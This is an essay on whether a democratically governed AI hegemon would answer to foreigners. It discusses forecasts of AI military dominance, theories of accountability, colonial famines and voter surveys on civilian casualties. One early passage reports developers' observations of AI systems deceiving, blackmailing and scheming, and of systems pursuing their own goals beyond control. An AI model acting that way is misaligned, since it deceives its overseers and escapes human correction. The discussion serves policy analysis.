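# Would a Democratic AI Hegemon Be Accountable to People Abroad?

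## What is claimed for a democratic winner, and what does the objection say?

Some people who build or write about artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to give one country so much military and economic power that no other could stand up to it. Some of them add that if one country is going to dominate, it should be a democracy. Their most careful argument is that any government with that much power will make bad decisions, but a democracy can notice and reverse them through elections, courts, a free press and open debate. The objection, which draws on an older debate in political science, is that those institutions answer to a country's own citizens, while most of the people a dominant power affects live abroad.

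An AI hegemon is a state, or a coalition led by one state, so far ahead in AI that no other state can resist it by force or economic pressure. The usual candidate is the United States, with or without its allies. People abroad are those who live outside the hegemon's territory and are not its citizens, whatever kind of government they have. If the hegemon were American, they would include Danes as well as North Koreans. Error correction is a political system's capacity to notice and reverse its mistakes.

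### What a decisive lead would be

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known account of such a lead in Situational Awareness (2024). He argues that the first country to have superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the most capable humans, could use billions of automated scientists and engineers for military research and complete decades of weapons development in a few years. He compares the resulting advantage to the American-led coalition's in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the victory to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could create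 an equally large gap, and that a few months might do so if AI systems improved themselves fast enough. He expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and disable submarines and mobile launchers before they fired.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes something similar in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a system that outdoes Nobel laureates in most fields and works at ten to a hundred times human speed. If only one country's military owned it, he writes, a war with anyone else would resemble a war between humans and mice. The gap could also widen by itself, since each generation of AI helps build the next. He is less sure than Aschenbrenner about nuclear deterrence, and says only that he would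 not want to bet on it.

These are all forecasts, and both men concede that progress could be slower. No state has such a lead now. In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) put American systems at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and urged policies that might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of that length would be enough for complete dominance. Anthropic expects the contest to continue, and warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

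Whether the winner is a democracy matters for accountability only if the winner controls its AI, and neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei takes that control for granted. Aschenbrenner expects new technical problems in making superhuman systems trustworthy, serious enough that the leader might have to stop for six months partway through. Amodei writes that AI systems are already unpredictable and hard to control, and that developers have seen deception, blackmail and scheming. If a system pursued goals of its own, the constitution of the country that built it would protect neither citizens nor foreigners.

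### The argument from error correction

Aschenbrenner writes that he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are. He trusts "mechanisms of error correction", together with experiment, competition and adaptation, to do better over time than anyone's present convictions. His case for a democratic winner is harder to dismiss because it does not rest on democracies having better values. Someone who thinks American foreign policy has been dreadful can still accept it, as long as they also think the United States is more likely than a dictatorship to discover its mistakes and change course.

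The case for a democratic winner is urgent because of what autocracies could do with strong AI. Every dictatorship so far has needed people to carry out its orders, and people can refuse or rebel. Aschenbrenner describes a state in which robot soldiers and police obey a single leader while AI examines each citizen for signs of disloyalty. No coup or uprising could succeed there, and the regime might last forever. Amodei adds that a balance of power would not remove this danger. Several autocracies with strong AI could hold one another in check, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, while each ruled a population unable to overthrow it. In his worst case, one autocracy represses its own people and conquers other countries, becoming a worldwide dictatorship.

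Together, the two essays give a reason to prefer a democratic winner, which is that a democracy is more likely to leave its mistakes reversible. Any winner will make errors, some of them grave, and will have the power to make them permanent. A permanent mistake is so much worse than one that lasts two presidential terms that even a modest difference in the chance of reversal could outweigh many other considerations.

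Both writers also expect benefits for the rest of the world. Amodei has called for an "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies gains the lead in AI and uses it to set terms for others. He thinks this coalition could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. Aschenbrenner thinks a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down for safety and enforce safety norms on everyone else, as it did for nuclear weapons through the non-proliferation regime. Anthropic makes the broadest claim, that if repressive regimes lead in AI, the transition to advanced AI is less likely to go well for their own citizens "or anyone else".

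The "anyone else" part needs an argument. Aschenbrenner counts a dictator's ability to impose his will on other countries among the dangers of superintelligence, but America's ability to enforce norms on other countries among the hopes. Something about who holds the power has to account for the difference. He admits that anyone would find it hard to resist using such power, and he looks to the wisdom of the Framers of the American constitution for restraint, but they were designing a government for Americans.

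### The objection

Set out in premises, the objection runs as follows.

1. Error correction in a democracy works through people. Voters remove a government, litigants take it to court, journalists publish what it hid, and crowds protest until it gives way.
2. People abroad mostly cannot do these things to the hegemon. They have no vote there, they often cannot sue there, and a protest in their own capital costs nobody a seat in the hegemon's legislature.
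3. So when the costs of a mistake fall mainly on people abroad, correction depends on whether the hegemon's own citizens notice the harm and care enough to act.
4. The advantage that supporters claim for a democratic winner may therefore fail to reach people abroad.

The conclusion is qualified with "may" because the argument doesn't establish how much citizens learn about harm their government does abroad, or what they do once they know. Those are factual questions, and citizens might turn out to be good at protecting the interests of people in other countries.

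The objection also applies only to errors whose harm falls almost wholly outside the country, such as a bad war on another continent or support for a brutal client regime. Many other errors would hurt citizens and foreigners alike. If an elected government ran reckless research on dangerous pathogens, its own voters would be at risk, and by stopping it they would protect everyone. The objection does not favour an authoritarian winner, since people abroad cannot vote in China either. It removes one reason to expect them to do better under a democracy but does not affect any other reasons.

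Nathan Robinson makes the objection more bluntly in *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* (Current Affairs, 2026), a reply to Amodei. He argues that "authoritarian" describes how a state treats its own people, while outsiders need to know whether it is aggressive, which does not follow from its being authoritarian. He notes that Amodei himself names the Chinese people as the likeliest victims of the Chinese Communist Party's use of AI. Robinson compares the two countries' records and concludes that the United States is a much greater threat to others. He cites Vietnam, the overthrow of foreign governments, the wars after September 2001 and the recent seizure of Venezuela's president, and finds nothing comparable in China's record.

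That comparison is polemical because it lists American conduct at length and hardly scrutinizes China's. But the conceptual point, that a state's form of government is at best indirect evidence of how it will treat foreigners, does not depend on the comparison. Robinson separates internal and external conduct too sharply, though, since how a state rules at home can carry over into what it does abroad. Anthropic holds that China's exports of surveillance technology have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent, and that the Chinese state already hacks governments and companies worldwide. A country's past conduct when it faced a stronger rival may also be a poor guide to what it would do without one.

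Amodei is more aware of the problem than Robinson acknowledges. His warning that a country could use its lead to gain power over others applies to any form of government, and he lists "democracies competitive in AI" second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among the actors who worry him. But his main fear about democracies is that they will harm their own people. He writes that they normally have safeguards that prevent their armed forces and intelligence services from being "turned inwards", and he worries that AI will let governments get round these safeguards. The surveillance he rules out absolutely is domestic. He also wants an international taboo, under which large-scale AI surveillance and propaganda, and some offensive uses of autonomous weapons, might count as crimes against humanity. On paper, this taboo would cover foreigners too, but it is less clear who would enforce it against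 a country that had already won.

### What it takes to hold power to account

The objection relies on a fairly strict idea of accountability. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, the political scientists Grant and Keohane (2005) say that accountability exists where some people have the right to hold a power-holder to a set of standards, judge whether it has met them, and penalize it if it has not. Both sides must accept the standards and the judges' authority as legitimate.

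This sense of accountability is narrower than the everyday one. A state that backs down because a rival threatens war has yielded to coercion, which does not count as accountability. Grant and Keohane also distinguish accountability from checks and balances, which stop an official from acting without someone else's agreement. Accountability comes after the act, although the prospect of a penalty can deter an official beforehand. In the American constitution, the president's veto is a check, and impeachment is a means of accountability.

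*The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* (Keohane 2003) stresses that accountability depends heavily on power. People who demand an account need information about what the power-holder did and some way to punish it. Stalin formally answered to the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet legislature, but a member who asked him to explain himself would soon have been killed. The powerful do not have to explain themselves to people who cannot punish them. An AI hegemon would be especially hard to hold accountable, because its lead by definition puts it beyond other states' force and economic pressure, and private citizens of those states have even fewer ways to threaten it.

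Grant and Keohane find two views in democratic thought of who has the right to hold officials accountable. Under the delegation model, the right belongs to those who entrusted officials with their power; under the participation model, it belongs to those whom the officials' decisions affect. Within a democracy these are roughly the same people, so an election satisfies both models. Across a border they are different people. An Iraqi may live for decades with the results of an American decision without ever having entrusted an American official with anything. But giving the right to everyone affected would entitle anyone who buys petrol to a say in OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. There is no world public with a settled membership that could hold officials accountable as a national electorate does at home.

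Grant and Keohane conclude that governments such as the American one answer to their citizens but that "this does not assure accountability to outsiders". They add that the mechanisms that make a government responsive at home can work against people elsewhere, which strengthens the objection. Farm subsidies are an example. Grant and Keohane report that rich countries spent seven times as much on them as on all official development aid, and that the subsidies severely harmed very poor countries. The farmers who gained could vote in the countries that paid the subsidies, unlike the farmers who lost.

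A powerful state may still choose to treat people abroad well, or someone else, perhaps a court or a legislature, may restrain it on their behalf. But people can have good treatment and a protector without having the power to demand an answer from the state, and evidence of either is easy to mistake for evidence of accountability.

American foreign aid shows that a government can treat people abroad well without being accountable to them. PEPFAR, the United States' global programme against HIV and AIDS, is credited with saving 26 million lives (Kates, Rouw and Nandakumar, *What We Know from the Latest PEPFAR Data*, 2026), but its patients had no power over the donor. On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, President Trump ordered a 90-day review of foreign aid. A stop-work order then froze payments even for services already under way. The administration later dissolved USAID,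 the government's aid agency, and cancelled most foreign assistance awards (KFF, *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review*, 2025). A waiver for life-saving help covered only certain services.

Others did try to restrain the government. Congress had appropriated more than $30 billion for foreign assistance in 2024, and organisations that usually received such money sued to have it spent. The administration resumed part of the funding, and a district court ordered it to commit about $10.5 billion before the money expired at the end of September 2025. The US Supreme Court then suspended that order for $4 billion of the total in a provisional ruling, *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025). The majority thought that the harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs appeared to outweigh the harm to the organisations, while three dissenting justices pointed out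 that the money would now never reach its intended recipients. Those recipients had benefited from the aid, and for a time from other people's efforts to save it, but they could never hold anyone to account themselves.

Aid is a mild case, because many people think a state owes foreigners no gifts, and withdrawing a benefit is different from inflicting an injury. But the relation would be the same if a hegemon could grant or withdraw access to advanced AI.

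The suit over the aid money comes close to what Rubenstein (2007), in *Accountability in an unequal world*, calls surrogate accountability, in which a third party acts for people too weak to impose a penalty themselves. She regards it as a second-best for an unequal world, usually inferior to ordinary accountability but able to provide some of the same benefits and a few of its own. The aid case suggests one reason it is usually inferior. An organisation that sues over a cancelled grant chooses which loss to contest, and it can settle or give up without asking the people who bear that loss.

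## Why would elected leaders take account of people who cannot vote for them?

The patients who depended on American aid were in a position that the philosopher John Stuart Mill had analysed in 1861, when Britain ruled India. His *Considerations on Representative Government* called it "about the worst" way to govern India to appoint a minister who answered to Parliament like other ministers, though that seemed the obvious arrangement. Mill argued that people are free when their government answers to them but live under a despotism when it answers to some other people, and that a despotism of twenty million may be no better than a despotism of one.

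### Mill on answering to the wrong people

Mill thought that English voters knew too little about what made India prosperous or miserable to judge its government, so officials could mismanage the country badly without anyone in England noticing. He also thought that the English, being politically active, intervened every now and then, "almost always in the wrong place", whereas an indifferent public would at least have left the administrators alone.

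The English public sometimes wanted to impose its own ideas on India. Many people in England were demanding that government schools there offer the Bible to pupils who chose it. They thought this was fair, but Indian parents would have seen it as forced conversion. More often the public intervened on behalf of English settlers, who had friends at home, access to newspapers and a common language with the voters. The settlers felt injured by any rule that protected Indians against them, and ministers usually found it safer in Parliament to give way. Mill even doubted that the Spanish crown would have tried to protect the native peoples of its American colonies if it had answered directly to Spanish opinion.

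Goodwill did not solve the problem, because only powerful Indians could reach the English public. Mill observed that deposed tyrants and privileged landholders easily found advocates in Parliament and the press, while the poor majority found none. He thought the one real benefit of parliamentary control was publicity, because officials who had to defend themselves in public might face one or two critics who understood the subject, even if everyone else's opinion was worthless.

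Mill's remedy was to keep voters at a distance. He wanted a permanent body of trained administrators to govern India, with no other duties and little to gain from misrule, while the elected government kept only a right to inspect and to veto. He had in mind the East India Company, which governed much of India until Parliament abolished its rule in 1858. Mill had worked for the Company for 35 years, so he was hardly neutral. He was defending its later form, in which it could profit little from misgovernment, but in 1770, when it collected Bengal's taxes, a famine there killed at least a million people. His remedy would also make India's rulers less accountable to British voters while leaving them accountable to hardly anyone else. He did not consider letting Indians hold their rulers to account, because he believed that they were too "backward" for self-government, though his diagnosis does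 not depend on that belief.

An AI hegemon might influence other countries without ruling any of them. Its voters would then have even less reason to follow events there, and companies with business abroad could take the place of the settlers. Close allies would be more like Canada and Australia in Mill's day. Those colonies ran their own internal affairs, but Britain could take them into a war without consulting them.

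### Leaders and their supporters

Mill generalized from the empires of his time. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues reach similar conclusions from selectorate theory, their account of how leaders stay in office. The theory assumes that leaders want to keep power and need supporters to do so, and that supporters who get too little in return will desert to a rival.

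The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader. In an American presidential election, this is all registered voters. The winning coalition is the smaller group whose support the leader needs. For an American president, this is the voters who deliver 270 votes in the Electoral College. For a dictator, it may be a few dozen generals, police chiefs and businessmen. Leaders can reward their coalition with private goods, such as cash or contracts, which go only to its members, or with public goods, such as clean water or national defence, which everyone in the country enjoys.

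The size of a ruler's coalition determines whether it is cheaper to keep its support with private rewards or public goods. A ruler with $50 million to spend could give ten generals $5 million each, which would be worth more to them than any water system. But the same money would give ten million voters only $5 each, and they would much prefer a water system that saved every household $100. An elected leader therefore has a selfish reason to provide public goods, which also benefit people who voted for someone else.

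This argument is a strong one for democracy at home, but it mostly fails for people abroad, because they are outside the selectorate and most public goods benefit only people inside the country. A few, such as a stable climate or the prevention of a pandemic, also benefit foreigners, even when leaders provide them for their own voters. But a government can also obtain public goods at foreigners' expense, such as cheap oil or one-sided trade terms. A leader who must please millions has particular reason to want these, whereas a dictator has more reason to want loot he can share among a few supporters.

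In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), Jessica Weeks objects that the members of a small coalition often have power of their own and need not fall with the leader. She also doubts that leaders in different kinds of dictatorship see the world in the same way. Both criticisms weaken the theory's account of dictatorships more than its account of elected leaders.

### Why an elected leader may prefer a dictator abroad

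*Intervention and Democracy* (Bueno de Mesquita and Downs, 2006) applies this reasoning to military intervention, starting with what the intervening leader needs from the target country to stay in office.

An elected leader who sends troops abroad has to give voters something in return. Usually that is a policy concession from the target country, such as help against a common enemy or an end to its weapons programme. The concession has to last, which depends on how the target country chooses its leaders. If it becomes a democracy, its new leader will need the support of millions of voters and will lose office by granting a concession that most of them hate. An autocrat needs only a few backers, so he can grant the concession, use the intervener's money to keep those backers loyal, and leave everyone else to suffer the consequences. So where the two publics want different things, the elected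 intervener does better with a compliant autocrat.

In this account, the leader installs or protects a dictator abroad to give voters at home the policy they want, because the leader is accountable to them. A dictator is unnecessary if the target country's own people already want that policy, since a democracy there will deliver it. West Germans mostly wanted protection from the Soviet Union, so the United States had little to lose by letting them vote.

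Bueno de Mesquita and Downs tested their predictions on interventions by democracies, autocracies and the United Nations since the Second World War. They found that intervention by any of the three did little or nothing to advance democracy in the target country, and often set it back.

The finding fits the theory but does not establish the interveners' motive. Governments tend to intervene in countries already in trouble, where the prospects for democracy may have been poor anyway. An intervener could also sincerely try to build a democracy and fail. The United Nations' record makes this explanation hard to dismiss, because the UN has no voters of its own to please, although it depends on governments that have them.

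Foreign aid offers another test, this time without soldiers. In *A Political Economy of Aid* (2009), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith studied aid from rich countries between 1960 and 2001 and concluded that donors were mainly buying policy concessions. They found that recipients whose leaders depended on small coalitions were the most likely to make such concessions. One example is Egypt's peace with Israel, which donors valued and many Egyptians disliked.

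### The leader's choice in numbers

A single condition can combine these considerations. It is the author's own illustration, and the numbers are invented. A leader takes an action that harms people abroad if

G − C − R > p × a × H

On the left, G is the leader's gain at home, C is the cost to citizens, and R is the cost that outsiders can impose, for instance by retaliating. On the right, H is the harm abroad, p is the chance that voters learn of it, and a is the weight they give it compared with the same harm to themselves, where 1 means they weigh the two equally.

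If G is 10, C is 3 and R is 4, the left side is 3, which is the leader's overall gain. If the harm abroad is 200 and voters have an even chance of learning about it, the right side is 0.5 × a × 200, or 100a. Voters stop the action only if a exceeds 0.03, that is, if they give a foreigner's loss more than 3 per cent of the weight they give their own. If a is 0.02, the leader goes ahead, even though the harm abroad is twenty times the gain at home.

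A weight of 0.03 is small, which could reassure a defender of democracy, but the weight required depends on how likely voters are to learn about the harm. If they had only a 5 per cent chance of learning about it, they would have to give it a weight above 0.3, ten times as much, to stop the same action. Surveys and election results are the evidence for how much weight real voters give. Advanced AI could change several of the terms, particularly R.

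Only the right side of the condition describes accountability, and the people who impose the penalty are not the ones who were harmed. R doesn't count as accountability because it is coercion. C doesn't count because, if large enough, it would make the leader hold back for the citizens' sake alone, as with reckless pathogen research.

### Famine under a government that answers to someone else

Accountability should work well against famine, because the harm is enormous and governments can often prevent it at modest cost. Amartya Sen's *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) argues that no independent democracy with a relatively free press has ever had a substantial famine. The victims are poor people who cannot buy food, so a government can save them by restoring their incomes, for example through paid public works. A government that faces elections, an opposition and critical newspapers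 has to make the effort. Sen contrasts India with China, where nearly 30 million people died between 1958 and 1961 while the government kept to its mistaken policies for three years and nobody was free to oppose them. India was poorer in many respects, but he says its famines stopped once it became a democracy.

The word "independent" is important here. Sen counts Ireland and India under British rule among the places that had famines, and *Insurance Against Famine* (Sen 1998) lists colonial economies alongside dictatorships. Yet Britain had an elected Parliament and an active press during the last of these famines, in Bengal in 1943. If accountability to British voters had been enough to protect Indians, it should have protected them then.

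Estimates of deaths in Bengal and the surrounding region range from 800,000 to 3.8 million. Japan had conquered Burma and cut off its rice. British forces had removed boats and rice stocks from parts of Bengal to keep them from an invader, and a cyclone and a crop disease had damaged the winter harvest. Military spending made prices rise much faster than rural wages. Other Indian provinces restricted grain exports, and the war cabinet in London sent little help, citing a shortage of ships.

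Historians still dispute how much each of these mattered. *Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency* (Ó Gráda, 2010) reports that officials at the time blamed hoarding by merchants, producers and consumers, and that the official inquiry repeated this. Sen's best-known explanation is that the problem was less a shortage of food than inflation and speculation, which raised the price of rice beyond what labourers could afford. Ó Gráda thinks the shortage was real. In a passage from his 2015 book on famine, quoted in *The Causes of the Bengal Famine* (2015), he blames a lack of political will to divert food from the war effort, rather than speculation. Churchill's critics go further and accuse him personally of indifference to Indian lives.

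*Markets & Famine*, by the economic historian who blogs as Pseudoerasmus (2015), makes clear that Sen and Ó Gráda disagree mainly about markets. Their disagreement matters less to the political question. If Sen is right about the cause, the government could have given people money or work, and if Ó Gráda is right, it could have brought in food. Either way, relief competed with the war for resources, and the people who would have lost from relief were closer to the British government than the people who were starving. In January 1943, according to a letter that Ó Gráda quotes, the Viceroy told Bengal's chief minister to find more rice for Ceylon even if Bengal went short.

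Bengal is still an imperfect test. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945, so voters could not have removed the government in 1943. They were also fighting for their own survival, and would probably have tolerated neglect they would have condemned in peacetime. Bengal had an elected provincial government too, though most of the poor could not vote for it. Its food minister, H. S. Suhrawardy, insisted in May 1943 that everyone keep preaching that there was enough to eat. Famines had also become rare in India after 1900, while Britain still governed it. This means foreign rule did not make famine inevitable, and later Indian governments do not deserve all the credit for preventing it.

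Publicity eventually helped. In August 1943 *The Statesman*, a British-owned newspaper in Calcutta, printed photographs of starving people that made headlines around the world and pushed the government to act. The army took charge of relief in October, but effective relief reached Bengal only after a record harvest in December. Mill had valued publicity too, though he expected it to come from the control that the British Parliament and people had over India's government. Sen thinks ordinary democratic pressure would have worked much sooner. ThePrint quotes his later view that public criticism and parliamentary pressure would not have allowed officials to think as they did. Parliament could have applied that pressure in 1943, but the starving had no way to make it do so.

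Others doubt that democracy protects even a country's own citizens so reliably. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, points to the famine in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, when India had both elections and a free press. Far fewer people died there than in the Bengal famine, so democracy may limit famines without always preventing them. That would be a weaker claim than Sen's, but people who could vote would still have fared much better than people who could not.

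### Ireland had seats in Parliament

One possible remedy is to give people abroad some representation in the country that dominates them. Mill rejected this for the settler colonies because he thought people half a world apart did not belong to the same public and could not deliberate together. Ireland was much closer, and it had sent members to the British Parliament since 1801. In the 1840s it held 105 of the 658 seats in the House of Commons.

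Blight began ruining the Irish potato crop in 1845. About a million people died in the following years, and at least another million emigrated. Politicians in London knew what was happening. In the summer of 1847, government soup kitchens fed about three million people a day, so the state could evidently provide relief on a vast scale. Yet the government closed the kitchens within months and shifted the cost of relief onto Irish local taxes, which the worst-hit districts could not pay.

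According to E-International Relations, Sen explains the Irish famine by the alienation of those in power from the starving. Other explanations give more weight to the size of the crop failure, or to a rigid faith in free markets that made ministers suspicious of relief anywhere. English labourers might also have suffered from that faith if their food supply had collapsed.

Irish members could speak in Parliament but could not outvote the British majority. In selectorate theory's terms, Ireland was part of the selectorate, but the government could form a winning coalition without it. The members also represented a very small part of the country. Most came from landowning families, and by 1850 only about 45,000 people on the island could vote, hardly any of them among the hungry. A modern democracy would have a much wider franchise than Britain did then, so the Irish case counts against token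 representation more than against representation in general. People abroad would need enough votes to change the result, and those votes would have to be cast by the people at risk.

### What the model leaves out

The condition treats a, the weight voters give to harm abroad, as fixed, but people can change it. In the early nineteenth century, hundreds of thousands of Britons signed petitions against slavery in colonies they would never see, and in 1833 Parliament voted to abolish it in most of the empire. The campaigners had little to gain, and they defeated a wealthy planters' lobby of the kind Mill expected to win. But Parliament paid the slave-owners £20 million in compensation and paid the enslaved nothing, which is close to what Mill would have predicted for a philanthropic cause.

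PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, is also hard to explain as a way to buy policy concessions. It had committed supporters in American churches, and leaders can also act on conscience. A president may not be thinking about the next election when refusing to do something cruel abroad.

The model overstates voters' power to punish a single act, because an election settles taxes, schools and many other issues with one vote. A voter appalled by a foreign war may still re-elect the government that started it because they think the opposition would be worse on every domestic issue. The condition also treats all foreigners alike, although voters may care much more about people in an allied country than about people in one they fear.

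Some people abroad have relatives who can vote in the dominant country. These emigrants hear from home when something goes wrong, and a politician who ignores them in a closely divided constituency risks losing the seat. But emigrants may not want what people in their home country want. Many Cuban Americans in Florida, for example, have long supported the American embargo on Cuba, which harms people still living on the island. A poor country that has sent few emigrants to the hegemon would not have even these advocates.

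## Do voters and the press punish harm done abroad?

Political scientists have used survey experiments to measure how much weight voters give to harm abroad. They show randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story and compare the groups' answers. Economists have studied how likely voters are to learn about such harm by tracking what American television news covered and what governments did when other stories filled the broadcast.

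### Iranian civilians and American soldiers

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) gave Americans a choice like the one President Truman faced in 1945. In July 2015, a representative sample read a mock news article about a war with Iran. In the story, as retold in The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, the United States imposed severe sanctions after catching Iran violating a nuclear agreement. Iran then attacked an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 military personnel, the same number of people who died at Pearl Harbor. The United States invaded, but the invasion stalled. The president could continue it, with 20,000 American soldiers expected to die, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. Some respondents read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, others that it would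 kill 2 million.

About 60 per cent approved of the strike when it would cause 100,000 deaths, and almost as many approved when it would cause 2 million. Sagan told The Harvard Crimson (2017) that the difference was statistically insignificant. When people had to say whether they preferred the strike to the invasion, the 1.9 million additional deaths reduced the share who preferred the strike by only eight points, from about 56 to about 48 per cent.

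At 2 million deaths, the strike kills 100 Iranian civilians for each American soldier it saves. Anyone who approved of it for the soldiers' sake valued an Iranian civilian's life at less than 1 per cent of a soldier's, unless they thought a long ground war would kill as many Iranians anyway. According to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons*, Republicans, older people and supporters of the death penalty were the most likely to approve.

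Critics object that respondents had to choose between two terrible options. Sagan and Valentino themselves tested a third option, a peace deal that would leave Iran's supreme leader as a spiritual figure without political power and protect him from prosecution. War on the Rocks reports that 41.1 per cent of respondents chose it. OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump* describes a rerun of the experiment with 2,500 Americans. People gave more varied moral judgements when they could say what they thought of the scenario without having to choose an option. Support for attacking civilians also fell sharply among people who had read ethical and legal arguments. Duck of Minerva's *Americans Oppose Killing Civilians. Reports Saying Otherwise Are Wrong* (2019) states this conclusion in its title.

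That title goes too far, but the criticism does show that the 60 per cent is not a fixed level of support for mass killing, and Sagan and Valentino don't claim it is. In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, they call the result deeply troubling and say they had themselves proposed research into what might change people's minds. The forced choice is also more realistic than it looks, because a government at war can often decide which options the public hears about. War on the Rocks points out that Truman concealed his willingness to accept a conditional Japanese surrender.

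These attitudes also exist outside the United States. Dill, Sagan and Valentino, in *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), ran experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. They found support for nuclear strikes when they would be more effective than conventional ones, but that support fell as expected civilian deaths rose. Valuing compatriots over foreign civilians and wanting retribution both help explain who supported the strikes.

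### How fast support falls as civilians die

Most wars involve fewer civilian deaths, and the results for smaller death tolls are more encouraging. Johns and Davies, in *Civilian casualties and public support for military action* (2019), report four experiments from 2010, two run in both the United States and Britain and two in Britain only. The American survey had 2,072 respondents, and the two waves of the British survey had 2,628 and 2,140. Support for force was always lower when more civilians would die.

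In one experiment, respondents read that air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme would kill 50, 500, 5,000 or 50,000 civilians and set the programme back by one year or ten. Support dropped noticeably between 50 and 500 deaths and again between 5,000 and 50,000, but very little between 500 and 5,000. The death toll seemed to affect support more than the length of the delay did, although that comparison depends on the values the researchers chose. In another experiment, the researchers varied the target country's main religion. Religion affected how willing Americans were to attack, but civilian deaths did not reduce support any less when the victims were Muslim.

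Descriptions of the victims made little difference. In the third experiment, British respondents read a newspaper-style report of an air strike that told the story of one dead civilian, who was a woman, a man or a two-year-old child. Some also saw a photograph. These details somewhat affected how uncomfortable people felt, but not whether they thought the strike was justified. Raising the death toll from 10 to 100 made the strike seem less justified without making people significantly more uncomfortable.

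The fourth experiment comes closest to measuring the weight voters give to foreigners. British respondents read that an intervention would kill between 5 and 5,000 people, either British service personnel or civilians in the other country. At 5 or 10 deaths, support did not depend on who would die. At higher numbers, support fell by 0.09 points on the response scale for each step up in British military deaths, almost twice the 0.05-point fall for each step up in foreign civilian deaths.

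A rough calculation, which Johns and Davies do not make, can convert those slopes into the weight people give a foreign civilian's death relative to a British soldier's. If each step multiplied the death toll by about the same factor, 5,000 civilian deaths reduced support by as much as some 200 military deaths, and a civilian death would have about 4 per cent of the weight of a soldier's. The real figure could be very different, because the gap between the two slopes was only weakly significant. The weight also evidently varies with the death toll. People react to the first hundred or so civilian deaths, but after that only a very large increase reduces their support further.

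People show more concern for enemy civilians when surveys present the trade-off as a general principle. Johns and Davies cite a survey in which 53 per cent of Americans agreed that military planners should limit the danger to enemy civilians even if this exposed American soldiers to greater danger. Among the British, 30 per cent wanted to attack mainly from the air to protect troops, 29 per cent mainly on the ground to protect ordinary people, and the rest were in the middle. Many people who accept such a principle may abandon it when it would mean losing 20,000 of their own soldiers.

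*Human Rights and Public Support for War* (2020), by Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks, reports experiments in which people in the United States and Britain were much less willing to attack a country that respected human rights than one that violated them, even when the dispute was about something else. Two further nationwide surveys found the same pattern, whether or not the country was an American ally. This restraint gives some protection to people abroad whose governments respect human rights, but less to those who live under cruel governments, even though they may die in the same air strikes as the officials who oppress them.

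Voters may also care about the laws of war partly because they want the enemy to obey them. Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* found qualified support for the idea that democracies comply when they expect reciprocity. An AI hegemon would have less to gain from reciprocity, since its enemies could do little to its people. However, its voters might expect its weapons to spare civilians. Walsh's *Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force* (2013) argues that people expect this of drones and other precise weapons, and so tolerate fewer civilian deaths from them.

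News of harm done abroad has had mixed effects on public support for real wars. In February 1991 American aircraft bombed a shelter at Amiriyah, in Baghdad, and killed several hundred civilians, many of them children. One poll found that 92 per cent of Americans knew about the bombing, but Johns and Davies report that support for the Gulf War did not fall. In 2004, news that American soldiers had abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib significantly reduced support for the Iraq War and approval of President Bush's handling of it. The two cases differ in many ways. The military could say it had mistaken the Amiriyah shelter for a command post, and it was winning the war. The photographs from Abu Ghraib showed deliberate cruelty, in a war that was going badly and that many politicians already opposed.

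### Reporters follow the politicians

Political opposition matters because American reporters tend to limit the opinions they print to the range expressed by people in power. Lance Bennett named this habit "indexing" in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990). He studied how *The New York Times* covered American funding for the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government in the 1980s. Critical opinions became rarer in the paper when congressional resistance weakened, although polls showed that most Americans still opposed the funding.

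John Zaller and Dennis Chiu looked for the same pattern over a longer period in *Government's Little Helper* (1996), which compared press coverage of foreign-policy crises between 1945 and 1991 with what members of Congress were saying. The coverage matched the mood in Congress, whether hawkish or doubtful.

Reporters have practical reasons for this. Members of Congress are easy to reach, they can affect what happens next, and quoting them protects a newspaper from the charge of inventing a controversy. A villager who survived an air strike offers none of these advantages. But a correlation between what members of Congress say and what the press reports does not prove that reporters follow politicians. A war that goes badly gives both reasons for pessimism, and news coverage can also influence politicians.

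If indexing is right, free inquiry protects people abroad mainly when someone powerful in the hegemon's capital takes up their cause. Opposition parties have an incentive to do so because they gain from a government's failures. Nobody in a one-party state has that incentive, so citizens of a democracy should still learn more than citizens of a dictatorship. But an opposition may attack the government for being too soft on foreigners, and when both main parties support a war, journalists may have hardly any official critics to quote. Congress can also open up a debate itself, as the Senate's Church Committee did in 1975 when it investigated the intelligence agencies.

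The press did cover civilian deaths in Iraq. Johns and Davies analysed *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from 2003 to 2011 and found that stories mentioned civilian casualties less often than military ones, though not by a huge margin, and that by the last year they mentioned civilian casualties more often. However, the reports on civilians were less detailed and often disputed or omitted the number of dead, which was what moved opinion in the experiments.

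### Disasters that compete with the Olympics

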